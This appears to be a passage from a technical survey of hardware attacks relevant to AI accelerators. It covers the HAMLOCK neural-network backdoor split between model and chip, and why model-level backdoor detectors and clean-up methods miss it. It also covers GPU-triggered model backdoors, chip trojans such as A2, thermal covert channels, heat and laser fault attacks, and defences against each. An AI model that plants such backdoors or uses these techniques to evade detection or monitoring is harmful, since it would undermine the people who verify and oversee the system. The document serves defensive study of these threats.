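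Both methods missed every HAMLOCK model, but they also missed every model with DFBA, a software backdoor that Amgain and colleagues used for comparison. These failures are therefore weak evidence that involving the chip makes a backdoor harder to detect.

Tests of individual inputs give clearer evidence. The detector in *IBD-PSC* (2024) scales up some of the model's parameters and flags inputs on which the model's confidence hardly changes. Another detector, TED, follows an input through the model's layers. As *TED-LaST* (2025) explains, it ranks how close the input is at each layer to other members of its predicted class, and an unusual path suggests a backdoor. The two detectors scored between 0.89 and 1.0 against DFBA but only 0.47 to 0.51 against HAMLOCK, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of patched and clean pictures. They examined the model without the hardware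 trojan, and they cannot detect a patched picture that the model classifies correctly.

Some detectors need only a system's inputs and outputs, so a customer could use them on the finished device, where patched pictures do get the wrong answer. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends other pictures into each input and raises an alarm if the prediction stays the same too often. With the trojan active, it scored 0.45 to 0.52, possibly because blending weakens the patch too much for the trigger to fire. BBCaL, a newer detector of this type, scored 0.37 to 0.60. But neither detector did much better against DFBA, so this result, too, is weak evidence that splitting the backdoor helps.

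The remaining defences try to remove a backdoor without finding it first. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) deletes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures and then retrains the network a little. Pruning alone had reduced the success of a face-recognition backdoor from 99% to zero. Amgain and colleagues avoided pruning by adjusting the altered neuron so that it was also active on clean pictures. Retraining fails because it changes weights to correct errors, and the model makes no errors on patched pictures. Even when the researchers gave the defender real patched pictures to train on, the training treated them as ordinary examples.

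The one-neuron attack still worked every time after each of these clean-up methods. The three-neuron attack worked between 89.5% and 100% of the time.

### Who could carry it out

The attacker has to alter both the model and the chip, and make sure that the altered model runs on the altered chip. Amgain and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In one, the attacker publishes an altered model, and a victim downloads it and sends it to a hardware manufacturer that is working with the attacker. In the other, the victim trains a clean model and gives it to a dishonest manufacturer, which alters the weights while preparing the model for the chip. The second needs only one dishonest company, but that company must have the full model, some sample pictures and control over the circuits.

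The attacker also has to connect the trojan to the right neurons. This is straightforward if the chip is built for one fixed model. On an accelerator that runs many models, the attacker's software has to assign the altered neurons to the infected arithmetic units. It would presumably also have to keep other neurons off those units, since any ordinary positive value could set off the sign-bit trigger. This would be much harder if the owner prepared the model with independent software.

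Amgain and colleagues focused on small devices with custom chips and excluded GPUs and CPUs. A GPU divides each layer among thousands of arithmetic units, and the division can change with the software version and the number of inputs processed together. The paper does not show that HAMLOCK would work on a GPU.

An attacker who controls only the model can also plant a backdoor that depends on which type of GPU runs it. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* describes how to alter a model so that its two highest scores for a chosen picture are almost tied, then adjust it until rounding differences between two types of GPU lead to different answers. In tests on H100s, A100s and other NVIDIA GPUs, this worked at least about 94% of the time for every pair whose results differed at all. The attack therefore has the grade *shown on data-centre hardware*, and it needs no hardware trojan. However, the attacker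 has to choose the exact pictures in advance, and success fell as the number of pictures grew. A single step of retraining removed about 94% of the backdoors in one type of network and nearly all of them in the other two.

### What a defender could still check

The HAMLOCK paper calls its trojan undetectable, but the researchers did not run any hardware tests against it. They argue that a neural network has too many internal states for testers to find the one that fires the trigger, and that normal variation between chips would hide the extra power use. The first argument is persuasive if testers can only submit pictures, but less so if they can load values directly into the arithmetic units, because about half of all random numbers are positive and the sign-bit trigger needs only one positive value. The exponent version with three neurons would be harder to set off. Physical inspection might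 also reveal the trojan.

An owner who trained the model can compare the chip's raw scores with those the original model gives in software, the same check that could expose a weight-replacing trojan. This doesn't work for someone who downloaded a model the attacker had already altered, because the chip and the software give the same scores unless the picture contains the attacker's patch.

That owner would have to check real inputs while the device is in use. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to do this for language models by recomputing a provider's outputs on trusted hardware and testing whether the differences are larger than normal numerical noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) predicts the exact outputs of several NVIDIA GPUs, including the H100, with software that runs on an ordinary processor. Nobody appears to have tried either method against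 HAMLOCK. An operator who rechecked a random 1% of inputs would have a 1% chance of catching any given patched picture and about a 63% chance of catching at least one of a hundred.

Because the payload acts on the final scores, the operator could recheck only the last layer, which would take much less computation. In ResNet-18 for ImageNet, that layer accounts for roughly 0.03% of the multiplications. The device would have to let the operator read the values that enter the layer. An even simpler check is to flag scores above their normal range, such as the 12.5 in the example above, though an attacker could respond with a smaller bias.

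Bhunia, who co-wrote the paper, told Help Net Security that an effective defence would both verify the finished silicon and monitor the model's internal behaviour during use. The paper suggests that design software could compare the prepared model with the chip's layout and look for connections the model doesn't need.

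## Searching finished chips for added circuits

The most direct way to verify a finished chip is to photograph its circuits and compare them with the design. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this on real chips from four manufacturing generations. One team altered the designs and the other looked for the changes. The second team found 37 of 40 changes, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features.

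### Comparing a chip with its design file

Digital chips consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job, such as inverting a bit or storing it. The design file lists which type of cell belongs at each position. The searchers had to check whether each position on the chip held the type listed.

The chips, which Moos had designed during his doctorate, were already manufactured, so the team couldn't add anything to them. He altered the design files instead, and his colleagues looked for differences between the files and the chips without knowing what he had changed or where. Altering the files makes little difference to the comparison, because changing either the file or the chip creates a mismatch between them, but it meant that the changes did not have to form a working trojan.

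The researchers removed material from the back of the chips by chemical and mechanical means, which destroys the chips but avoids stripping off the layers of wiring one at a time. They then took several thousand pictures of the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope, and software joined the pictures and aligned them with the design file. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

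In these pictures, the vias (tiny vertical metal connections) appear as bright dots, and most types of cell have their own pattern of dots. The software scored every cell of each type against one example of that type. It compared the whole pictures first, then only the vias if necessary. A person had to check the cells with poor scores.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) lists the results for 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another, six on each chip. The researchers also searched the same pictures with their own method, which found all 24.

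| Generation | Found in 2023 | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 3 | 343 | 91 |

The searchers' 37 finds included all of the other 16 changes, some of which seem to have involved filler cells that only occupy empty space. The 496 false alarms came from more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000, and a person could check all 496 by eye in a few hours. On the 28-nanometre chip, only three of the 346 flagged cells were real changes.

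### Cells that look alike

The 2023 study did not establish whether the misses came from poor pictures or from the cells themselves. To find out, Dorschel and colleagues combined 50 examples of each type of cell, keeping only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removes nearly all the noise. They then scored how closely the vias matched in every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, with 1 meaning that all the vias match. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.5 for the 28-nanometre one.

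Five pairs of 28-nanometre cells scored exactly 1. Four of them were an inverter, which flips a bit, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each. Sharper images of the same kind would not tell these cells apart. Methods that show how the silicon was chemically treated might, but they would be expensive to use on a whole chip.

An attacker who knew this would choose the pairs that look alike, whereas the 2023 team replaced cells more or less at random. Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor, to show what such an attacker could do. Swapping two inverters and buffers in the 28-nanometre version made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture the altered chip, so the attack counts as *simulated*. The attack also has no trigger, and a program that tried something forbidden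 would expose it.

Designers can prevent these swaps by excluding the nine types of cell in the five matching pairs. Doing so enlarged the 28-nanometre design by 0.013% and slowed it by 0.047%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

The new method's weakness is false alarms. At 65 nanometres, it misidentified bright flaws in the pictures as vias. The paper reports that the method reduced false alarms in three of the four generations, but its table shows a reduction in only two.

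### A2, a trojan that stores charge

A digital trigger that counts events needs dozens of gates. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, replaced the counter with a capacitor, a component that stores charge. They connected it to a wire in a processor that ordinary programs rarely switch between zero and one. Each time the wire switches on, a small capacitor shares its charge with a larger one and raises the larger one's voltage:

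voltage step = (supply voltage − present voltage) × small capacitance / (small + large capacitance)

Suppose the small capacitor has a ninth of the large one's capacitance. Each time the wire switches, the large capacitor's voltage rises by a tenth of the remaining gap to the supply voltage. Ignoring leakage, it passes half the supply voltage after seven switches, because 1 − 0.9⁷ is 0.52. Charge leaks away constantly, so occasional switching has no lasting effect. If a program is written to switch the wire rapidly, the capacitor charges faster than it leaks, and the payload then changes the bit that records whether a program has full control of the processor.

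Yang and colleagues put the trojan in the OR1200, an open-source processor, and had the chip manufactured in a 65-nanometre process. The trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about 1/160,000 of the chip's area. A digital circuit that did the same job needed 91 cells and about 30 times the area. The trojan fitted into the gaps that layout software leaves between cells, so a foundry could add it without moving anything.

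The A2 attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, so its grade is *shown on other hardware*. The trigger fired after an average of 7 to 14 switches, depending on its version and the switching speed. Five ordinary test programs did not set it off at any of the six temperatures.

The trojan was also hard to detect by its power use or its effect on timing. According to simulations, the trigger used at most half a microwatt, while the processor drew around 20 milliwatts and the readings varied by plus or minus 3 microwatts. The trojan added 1.2 picoseconds of delay to one wire, in a processor with a clock period of about 4,000 picoseconds.

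Yang and colleagues did not try most of the published detection methods on the chip, but argued that A2 would evade them. One method compares a chip's power use, heat and electromagnetic emissions with those of a chip known to be clean, but it can detect only trojans that make up at least 0.01% of the circuit. A2 is smaller than that, and so are some accelerator trojans, including HAMLOCK in the largest design its inventors tested.

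"A2: Analog Malicious Hardware" predicts that electron microscopes would be of little help, because the added gate looks much like any other. That is a good reason to doubt a search without a reference, but someone with the design file could notice a gate where the design has a filler cell or an empty space. Puschner and colleagues found all the changes of this kind that they looked for. Nobody appears to have tried their method on a chip containing A2.

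### Catching A2 in use, or keeping it out

Yang and colleagues suggested monitoring the chip while it runs. Hou, He and colleagues (2018), in *R2D2*, did this with a circuit that counts how often a chosen wire switches within a fixed period and interrupts the processor if the count exceeds a limit. A burst of switching can fall across two periods, so the limit must be no more than half the number of switches the trojan needs. Their version of the A2 trojan needed about 180, and they set the limit at 64. In simulation, the alarm came before the trojan fired. They also manufactured a 130-nanometre chip with both the trojan and the detector, and *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (2018), a longer version of the paper, reports that the method worked on that chip too.

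The researchers monitored the same wire that they had connected to their trojan, whereas a real defender would have to guess which wire to monitor. In the OR1200, about 3% of all wires hardly switched during a test program, so an attacker would have many to choose from. The original A2 also needed far fewer switches, so the monitor's limit would have to be around five. That could cause false alarms, although Hou and colleagues point out that the processor could respond with a quick check of its privilege settings and then continue.

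In *T-TER*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) try to keep the trojan out instead. Their software surrounds important wires with guard wires, so that a foundry can't connect anything to them without cutting or moving a guard. The designer can detect such a change by sending a pulse along the guard and timing its reflection. The researchers tested the idea on layouts and report an overhead of about 1%. The designer has to choose which wires to guard. This is easier in a processor, which has a privilege bit to protect, than in an accelerator, where an attacker might gain from changing any of a great many weights or scores.

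Another approach is to build sensors into the chip. *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024) describes a 65-nanometre encryption chip with 16 overlapping sensors in its top two layers of wiring. The sensors measure electromagnetic emissions while the chip is running and don't require a trojan-free chip for comparison.

### Checking the design before manufacture

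Checking the design can't reveal what a foundry adds later, but it might expose a dishonest vendor of circuit blocks. For *VeriChat*, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to open-source design tools and gave it the source code of a small encryption block containing a trojan. Random input would trigger the trojan about once in 17 million tries. VeriChat identified seven one-bit registers that the block didn't need, simulated the trigger and, on the third attempt, produced a formal proof that the block could leak its key.

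The demonstration was easier than a real search. The researchers designed and planted the trojan themselves, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors*, and one of the surplus registers was called "trojan_armed". VeriChat also worked from readable source code, whereas some vendors encrypt their blocks, as Xilinx does with the DPU.

*SPICED* (2024) similarly uses a language model to search analogue designs for A2-type circuits. Attackers can use language models too. *LATENT* (2025) proposes using them to invent varied analogue trojans, and argues that existing detectors are not robust to new designs.

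### How many chips to destroy

Because imaging with an electron microscope destroys the chip, a buyer can test only a sample. If a fraction p of a large batch contains a trojan and the buyer picks n chips at random, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of including at least one altered chip, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. If only 0.1% are altered, the buyer needs about 3,000 samples to reach 95%. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/p samples, where p is the fraction of chips altered.

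The calculation assumes that the inspection always recognises an altered chip. If it recognises only half of them, with each miss independent of the others, 300 samples give a 78% chance of finding one, instead of 95%. But misses may not be independent. If an attacker has swapped two cells with identical via patterns, the inspection will probably miss every altered chip, however large the sample.

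The number of chips that contain the trojan depends largely on where the attacker works. A foundry prints all the wafers of a product from the same set of masks, the stencils that define the circuits. A trojan in the masks is therefore in every chip, so inspecting one sample is enough. To alter only 1% of the chips, an attacker would need a second set of masks or have to swap dies during packaging. An attacker with a particular victim in mind might alter a single chip. If a buyer receives 10,000 accelerators and destroys 300 to inspect them, the chance of finding that chip is 3%.

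X-rays could in principle avoid the destruction. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes three-dimensional pictures of a modern chip with a resolution of 4 nanometres. But the sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the researchers had cut it out of the chip. *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (Fattaruso, 2024) reports that the picture took 40 hours of measurement and that future equipment might reduce this to one hour. Even at one hour per 25 square micrometres, imaging one square millimetre would take about four and a half years. An earlier X-ray method doesn't require cutting out a sample, but its resolution was about 19 nanometres.

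### A data-centre accelerator without its design files

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors. If a third of them are in standard cells of about ten transistors each, the GPU has about 11 billion cells, thousands of times as many as Puschner and colleagues examined on their four chips combined. At their rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells, someone would have to check 3.7 million cells by eye. At ten seconds each, this would take about 10,000 hours. A government or a large company could pay for this work on one chip, but probably not on 300.

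The true figure could be much higher, because Rubin's features are far smaller than those of a 28-nanometre chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even harder to tell apart as they shrink. But they studied only one set of cells from each generation, so the trend could partly reflect those particular sets. The package also adds work, since inspectors would have to separate and prepare each compute die and memory chip they wanted to check.

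A2 might be harder to use in a GPU, which has thousands of arithmetic units, than in a small processor. Yang and colleagues expected large processors to offer an attacker more suitable wires, but they also saw a problem with duplicated arithmetic units. A program can't always control which unit does its work, so the trojan would need a connection to every unit or would work only some of the time.

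Most buyers lack the chip's design file, which is a bigger obstacle than the number of cells. They can only compare chips with one another, which reveals a trojan present in some of the chips but not one present in all of them. Comparing power use or heat has the same limitation, because it requires at least one chip known to be clean.

The designer has the file and could do the comparison, or let an independent laboratory do it under a confidentiality agreement. No maker of data-centre accelerators appears to have published such a test. The comparison would mainly help catch changes made by a dishonest foundry or packaging company. A trojan that entered through a licensed block or a compromised design tool, as in *Evil from Within* or *FINN-Tro*, would also be in the design file, so the comparison would find no difference.

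## Heating chips to cause errors, and reading data from their warmth

A chip that matches its design can still make errors if someone heats it enough. In *The Temperature Side Channel and Heating Fault Attacks* (2013), Hutter and Schmidt used a laboratory hot plate to heat an ATmega162, an eight-bit microcontroller from a family common in industrial equipment and smart cards. The heat caused errors in a cryptographic calculation, and they used those errors to work out the chip's secret key.

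### The hot plate

The ATmega162's maker rates it for use at up to 125 °C. Hutter and Schmidt laid the chip face down on the plate, measured the temperature above and below it, and adjusted the heat by hand. They could reach 150 °C in about five minutes. The chip stopped responding above roughly 160 °C. In a narrow range just below that, it kept running but sometimes gave wrong answers. Most of the errors occurred between 152 and 158 °C, and the average was 154.4 °C.

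The researchers held the chip between 150 and 160 °C for about 70 minutes while it did an RSA calculation every 0.65 seconds. RSA is a widely used method of encrypting and signing data, and its private key depends on two secret prime numbers. The chip gave 100 wrong results, about one in 65 calculations, and 31 of them revealed one of the primes. The other 69 came from errors in communication or in parts of the calculation that don't expose the key. Some wrong results occurred more than once, so certain parts of the chip are probably more sensitive to heat than others.

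Other chips of the same type began to fail at slightly different temperatures, but the attack worked on every one within 30 minutes. Heat can also help other kinds of fault injection. In *Clock Glitch Attacks in the Presence of Heating*, Ege, Korak and colleagues heated an eight-bit microcontroller of the same family and briefly disturbed its clock. The heat made some faults easier to cause by widening the span of time in which a disturbance worked, as the setup-time inequality would predict.

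### Why one error reveals the key

To sign a message m, an RSA chip calculates m^d mod n, the remainder when m^d is divided by n. The number n is public, but the exponent d and the two prime factors of n, p and q, are secret. Many chips save time by doing the calculation separately modulo p and modulo q, which are much smaller than n, and then combining the two remainders.

With p = 11, q = 13 and d = 103, n is 143. Suppose the message is 2:

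- 2^103 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11;
- 2^103 leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 13;
- the only number from 0 to 142 with both of these remainders is 63, so the correct signature is 63.

Now suppose heat disturbs the second calculation, and it gives 12 instead of 11. The only number with remainders 8 and 12 is 129, so the chip outputs 129. Both signatures leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 11, so the difference between them must be a multiple of 11. The attacker subtracts one from the other and finds the largest number that divides both the difference and n:

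gcd(129 − 63, 143) = gcd(66, 143) = 11

Dividing 143 by 11 gives the other prime, 13, and the attacker can then calculate the private key. In practice n has hundreds of digits and is far too large to factor directly, but a computer can find a greatest common divisor in a fraction of a second.

An error of any size, at any moment, works as long as it affects only one of the two halves of the computation. This suits a hot plate, which offers no control over timing. The halves take equally long, so errors should hit them about equally often. Of the 31 useful errors, 16 revealed one prime and 15 the other.

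A chip can protect itself by checking each signature with the public exponent, which is 7 in this example, before releasing it. For the correct signature, 63^7 mod 143 is 2, the original message, but for the faulty one, 129^7 mod 143 is 90, so the chip would detect the error.

The arithmetic units of an AI accelerator have no comparable weakness, because neural networks tolerate most small errors. The closest equivalent on a GPU is the security processor, which holds the keys for signing attestations. An attacker would need to cause a fault in that processor while keeping the rest of the chip working well enough to deliver the faulty signature.

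### A lamp and a Java program

Heat can also give an attacker control of a computer. In *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) used heat from a desk lamp to break out of a Java virtual machine, which runs untrusted programs and is supposed to confine them. The virtual machine checks a program's types before running it. If the program says that a pointer (a stored memory address) leads to an object of type B, the check ensures that it can't lead to anything else, as long as the memory keeps its contents. The researchers wrote a program that passed the check and then waited for a memory error.

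The program filled much of the computer's memory with objects of about 1,024 bytes each, one of type A and hundreds of thousands of type B. Nearly every field in every object contained the address of the single A object, so a random bit flip would probably damage a copy of that address. Flipping a bit that represents 1,024 or more moves the address by a whole number of objects, so the new address probably points to a B object. If the bit represents a smaller value, the new address usually points to another place in or near the A object.

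In both cases, the program follows the damaged address to a field that should hold the address of a B object but holds the address of the A object. It now has two pointers to the same object, one labelled A and the other B. It can store an ordinary number through one and use that number as an address through the other. This lets it write anywhere in the virtual machine's memory and take over.

With 467 megabytes available to IBM's virtual machine, the program created 422,066 objects with 249 useful pointers each. In each pointer, flipping any one of 26 of the 32 bits would work, so about 2.7 billion of that memory's 3.9 billion bits, or 70%, were useful to the attack.

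Govindavajhala and Appel then used software to flip random bits anywhere in a computer's memory, including the parts outside the program's control. In 3,032 trials the attack succeeded 33% of the time and caused a crash 13% of the time. The other flips had no effect that mattered. If errors keep arriving one at a time, the attack ends with either a success or a crash, so the chance of success is

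0.33 / (0.33 + 0.13) ≈ 71%

For the physical attack, the researchers opened a desktop PC and placed a 50-watt spotlight bulb about two centimetres from the memory chips. Isolated errors appeared as the chips warmed to between 80 and 100 °C, which took about a minute. The attack worked against both IBM's and Sun's virtual machines. It succeeded in roughly the predicted 71% of about 15 attempts on IBM's. In earlier attempts, too much heat had caused so many errors that the operating system damaged its own files on the disk, and the researchers had to start the machine from a CD.

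An attacker who couldn't open the case would have to heat the whole computer, and Govindavajhala and Appel expected a typical desktop processor to fail before the memory did. ECC memory would stop most of these attacks. It stores 72 bits for every 64 bits of data, so it can correct any single-bit error and detect any double-bit error. Most PCs lacked it in 2003, but data-centre servers and GPUs normally have it. The researchers also recommended that a computer treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as a possible attack and stop running untrusted programs.

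### How hot a data-centre GPU can get

The lamp and hot-plate methods are both graded *shown on other hardware*. Modern processors are harder to overheat because they slow down well below 150 °C. *Hot Pixels* (Taneja, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that the processor in a fanless Apple laptop lowered its speed to stay at about 93 °C, and that one phone processor did so at 90 °C. Data-centre GPUs also typically slow down at roughly 90 °C and shut down not far above that, though limits vary by model.

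The ATmega162 began to fail about 60 °C above that level. A working GPU on a hot plate would most likely slow down and then switch itself off, which would interrupt the work but not produce wrong answers. To cause errors, the attacker would first have to keep the thermal protection from reacting, for example by feeding it false temperature readings.

A GPU might make errors below 152 °C. That figure comes from one old and fairly slow microcontroller, and Hutter and Schmidt said that researchers would have to repeat the work on newer chips. The critical temperature depends on how much spare time each clock cycle has, and a GPU running close to its maximum speed may have little. But its maker chooses the clock speed so that the chip works correctly at any permitted temperature, so a healthy GPU shouldn't fail before its thermal protection reacts.

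The lamp is a closer comparison, because GPU memory can run at 80 °C or more under heavy load. But modern memory can refresh its cells more often when hot, so that they keep their charge, and ECC corrects many of the remaining errors. No published experiment appears to have made a data-centre GPU produce wrong results by heating it from outside.

### What a chip's temperature reveals

Heat also leaks data from a chip, because a circuit that switches more bits uses more power and gets warmer. Hutter and Schmidt exposed the back of an ATmega162 and put a platinum thermometer directly against the silicon. The chip wrote the same byte into 24 registers repeatedly for ten seconds. By the end, its temperature was between about 26.6 and 26.8 °C, depending on how many of the byte's eight bits were ones. The researchers averaged 100 runs for each value to make the difference clear. Measuring on the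 outside of the package gave a slightly weaker signal.

Even a perfect measurement of this kind gives only the number of ones. A byte with four ones could still have any of 70 values. The signal is also slow, because heat takes time to spread through the silicon and the package, and everything the chip does in the meantime blurs together. The thermometer needed 100 milliseconds to respond, and a one-gigahertz chip goes through 100 million clock cycles in that time. An attacker could therefore learn something only if the chip repeated the same secret operation for a long time, such as checking a password in a loop.

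A GPU repeats the same operations when it runs a neural network, but the signals from its many arithmetic units mix, as they do in other side channels. A temperature reading could show when the GPU is busy, but it is very unlikely to reveal an individual weight.

Heat can also make memory keep a trace of its data after losing power. Each cell of on-chip memory settles at zero or one when the power comes on, and most cells favour one of the two. Hutter and Schmidt stored random data in an ATmega162 and kept it at about 100 °C for 36 hours with a raised supply voltage. Afterwards, 919 of the 6,144 cells tested favoured a different value, and in 96% of those cases the new value matched the stored data. Reading all the cells after a restart gave 63% of the stored bits correctly, compared with 50% from guessing, and the result was the same a week later.

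This mainly threatens keys that stay in the same place for months. An attacker with several devices that share a key could combine the readings to recover more of it. Model weights pass through an accelerator's on-chip memory too quickly to leave much of a trace.

### Two programs that communicate through heat

A temperature signal is much easier to read when it is sent deliberately. In a covert channel, a program that can access secret data but isn't allowed to send it anywhere passes it to a second program that is allowed to send data but can't access the secret. The first program does this by changing something the second can observe. González-Gómez, Cordero-Zuñiga and colleagues used a GPU's temperature for this in *The First Concept and Real-world Deployment of a GPU-based Thermal Covert Channel* (2023).

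The sender makes the GPU work hard for a moment to send a one and leaves it idle to send a zero. The receiver reads the GPU's temperature sensor, which ordinary users can do with NVIDIA's standard software. It records a one if the temperature rises within a fixed time and a zero if it doesn't. The fastest rates were 1.38 bits per second on a GeForce RTX 2070, a gaming GPU, and 8.75 bits per second on a Jetson TX2, a small computer for embedded devices.

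The researchers sent the bits in short packets because the GPU doesn't cool completely between 1s, so leftover heat builds up. With 12-bit packets, the error rate was 1% on the gaming GPU and 1.5% on the Jetson. With 32-bit packets, it was about 9% and 14%.

González-Gómez and colleagues also tried to block the channel by changing the GPU's speed whenever its temperature moved away from a target. About 78% of packets then contained errors. The defence slowed other programs on the gaming GPU by less than 10%, but slowed those on the Jetson much more. An older method, which switches between a high and a low speed at fixed intervals, corrupted up to 98% of packets but slowed programs on the gaming GPU at least twice as much. A simpler defence is to stop ordinary users from reading the sensor, though a program can still detect indirectly that a hot GPU has slowed down.

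### Hot Pixels

Taneja and colleagues used this indirect method to steal information through a web browser. Processors constantly adjust their speed to stay within power and temperature limits. If a chip is already at one of these limits, processing data with more ones can slow it slightly more. The attacker can detect this slowdown without a sensor, because the same task takes longer to finish.

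The victim visits the attacker's web page, which contains a second website in a frame. The attacker's code can't read the frame, but it can apply visual effects to it. The code turns one pixel pure black or white, enlarges it to fill the window and applies a heavy set of effects hundreds of times. A white pixel consists of 24 ones and a black pixel of 24 zeros, so the white one usually takes longer to process. The attacker can repeat this for each pixel to build a picture of what the victim sees on the other website.

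The attack recovered recognisable images on seven devices, including an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 and an AMD Radeon RX 6600. To confirm the cause, the researchers fixed the speed of two of the GPUs, and the difference between black and white pixels disappeared. The attack's name is slightly misleading for the Radeon card, which slowed down because it reached its 100-watt power limit, not because it was too hot. Each pixel took about eight seconds on that card, so a 100-by-100-pixel image would take about 22 hours.

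These rates are enough to steal a password or a cryptographic key, but not a model. The table doesn't account for errors or error-correction bits, and it assumes a small language model with a billion two-byte weights. The times for Hot Pixels are only for comparison, since that attack reads pixels, not files.

| Method | Device | Bits per second | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a billion weights |
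|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal covert channel | Jetson TX2 | 8.75 | 29 seconds | 58 years |
| Thermal covert channel | GeForce RTX 2070 | 1.38 | 3 minutes | 367 years |
| Hot Pixels | Several GPUs | about 0.1 | 43 minutes | about 5,000 years |

Apple, NVIDIA, AMD, Qualcomm, Intel and Google's Chrome team acknowledged the problem when Taneja and colleagues reported it. No fixes were known at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Hot Pixel' Attack Steals Data From Apple, Intel, Nvidia, and AMD Chips*. Apple's Safari browser already had some protection, because it doesn't send a user's login cookies to a website embedded in a frame on another site, so the frame shows nothing private. Chrome's developers were considering the same change. A chip that runs well below its limits doesn't need to slow down, so it doesn't leak data in this way, but it performs less well.

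### Has anyone installed malicious firmware with heat?

In *Temperature*, an article in the chip-industry publication Semiconductor Engineering, Scott Best of Rambus, a company that sells security circuits for chips, describes an attacker who shines a laser into the back of a working chip to create "heat spots" about 100 nanometres across. In his account, the laser strikes as the chip checks its firmware's signature, so the check gives the wrong result and the attacker's firmware starts. That firmware then changes permanent settings so that the chip accepts malicious code from then on.

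A laser can cause errors in a chip, but normally through light rather than heat. A photon with a wavelength of 1,000 nanometres carries about 1.24 electronvolts, enough to free an electron in silicon, which takes about 1.12. The electric field inside a transistor pulls the freed electrons away, producing a small current. With enough light, this current can switch the transistor. *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack*, by Ledger Donjon, the security research team at a cryptocurrency wallet maker, explains laser faults in the same way.

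The current fades almost as soon as the light stops, so an attacker can disturb a single step of a program, which heat is too slow to do. Best also says that the laser pushes charge into parts of the chip, which fits a light-induced current better than heating. The figure of 100 nanometres is also doubtful, because an ordinary lens can't focus this light to a spot much smaller than 500 nanometres, about half its wavelength, though special lenses pressed against the silicon can focus it more tightly.

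Best said the experiment came from a recent paper, but the article doesn't name it. One candidate is *Laser-Induced Fault Injection on Smartphone Bypassing the Secure Boot*, which describes a laser attack on an Android phone's boot sequence. The subject matches, but nothing confirms that Best meant this paper.

Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes a better-documented case, an attack on a small commercial chip for storing secrets. The researchers used a laser to bypass the chip's signature check and run their own firmware, but their further attempts on its protected storage failed. Tropic Square (2026), the chip's maker, confirmed that the weakness affects both firmware updates and secure boot.

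Lasers can also change a chip by heating it. *Local Heating Attacks on Flash Memory Devices* (2009) describes an experiment in which an inexpensive laser on a microscope altered the contents of flash memory by heating its cells. The cells were too small to change one at a time. Heating them from the back of the chip was harder, and the slides for the talk report no noticeable change after 30 minutes with a 50-milliwatt laser. A few altered bits might help an attacker work out a key, but they wouldn't turn the manufacturer's firmware into the attacker's and would normally just make the firmware's signature invalid.

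Installing malicious firmware with a laser or a voltage glitch is graded *shown on other hardware*. Installing it with heat alone is graded only *alleged*.

### AMD's protection for the back of the chip

Attackers aim lasers at the back of a chip because dense metal wiring covers the front. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that most high-performance chips sit face down in their packages, with the bare silicon of the back on top. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so someone who removes the lid and thins the silicon can watch the transistors switch or disturb them with a laser.

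AMD has twice declined to treat its older chips' vulnerability to optical probing as a flaw. In a February security notice, *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026), the company acknowledged that researchers could recover secret configuration data from its 7-series FPGAs by taking optical measurements through the back of the chip. It said the attack was outside the chips' threat model, the list of attacks they are meant to resist. In *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026), from September, AMD reached the same conclusion about another attack and suggested protective enclosures or coatings for customers at high risk. Both attacks read data and did not cause faults, but they needed the same kind of access as a laser attack.

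In November 2026 AMD announced Versal TR ("tamper-resistant") chips, which have built-in protection. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which reproduces the company's press release, AMD bonds a second die full of sensors to the back of the main one, covering the whole surface, to detect physical attacks. If someone tampers with the second die or removes it, the chip won't start. Versal TR also has improved detectors for voltage glitches, including glitches on two supply lines at once. Another sensor monitors the ageing of memory cells to protect keys. AMD doesn't say how this sensor works, but it might detect ageing such as the traces that Hutter and Schmidt found in heated memory.

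These chips can run neural networks, but AMD designed them for uses such as defence systems, industrial equipment and data-centre networking, not to replace large GPUs. Adding a similar die to a data-centre GPU would be difficult because heat leaves through the back of the chip, and the extra die would sit between the silicon and the cooler. Cooling also makes a laser attack on a GPU harder, since the attacker would have to remove the cooler to reach the silicon and still keep the chip from overheating.

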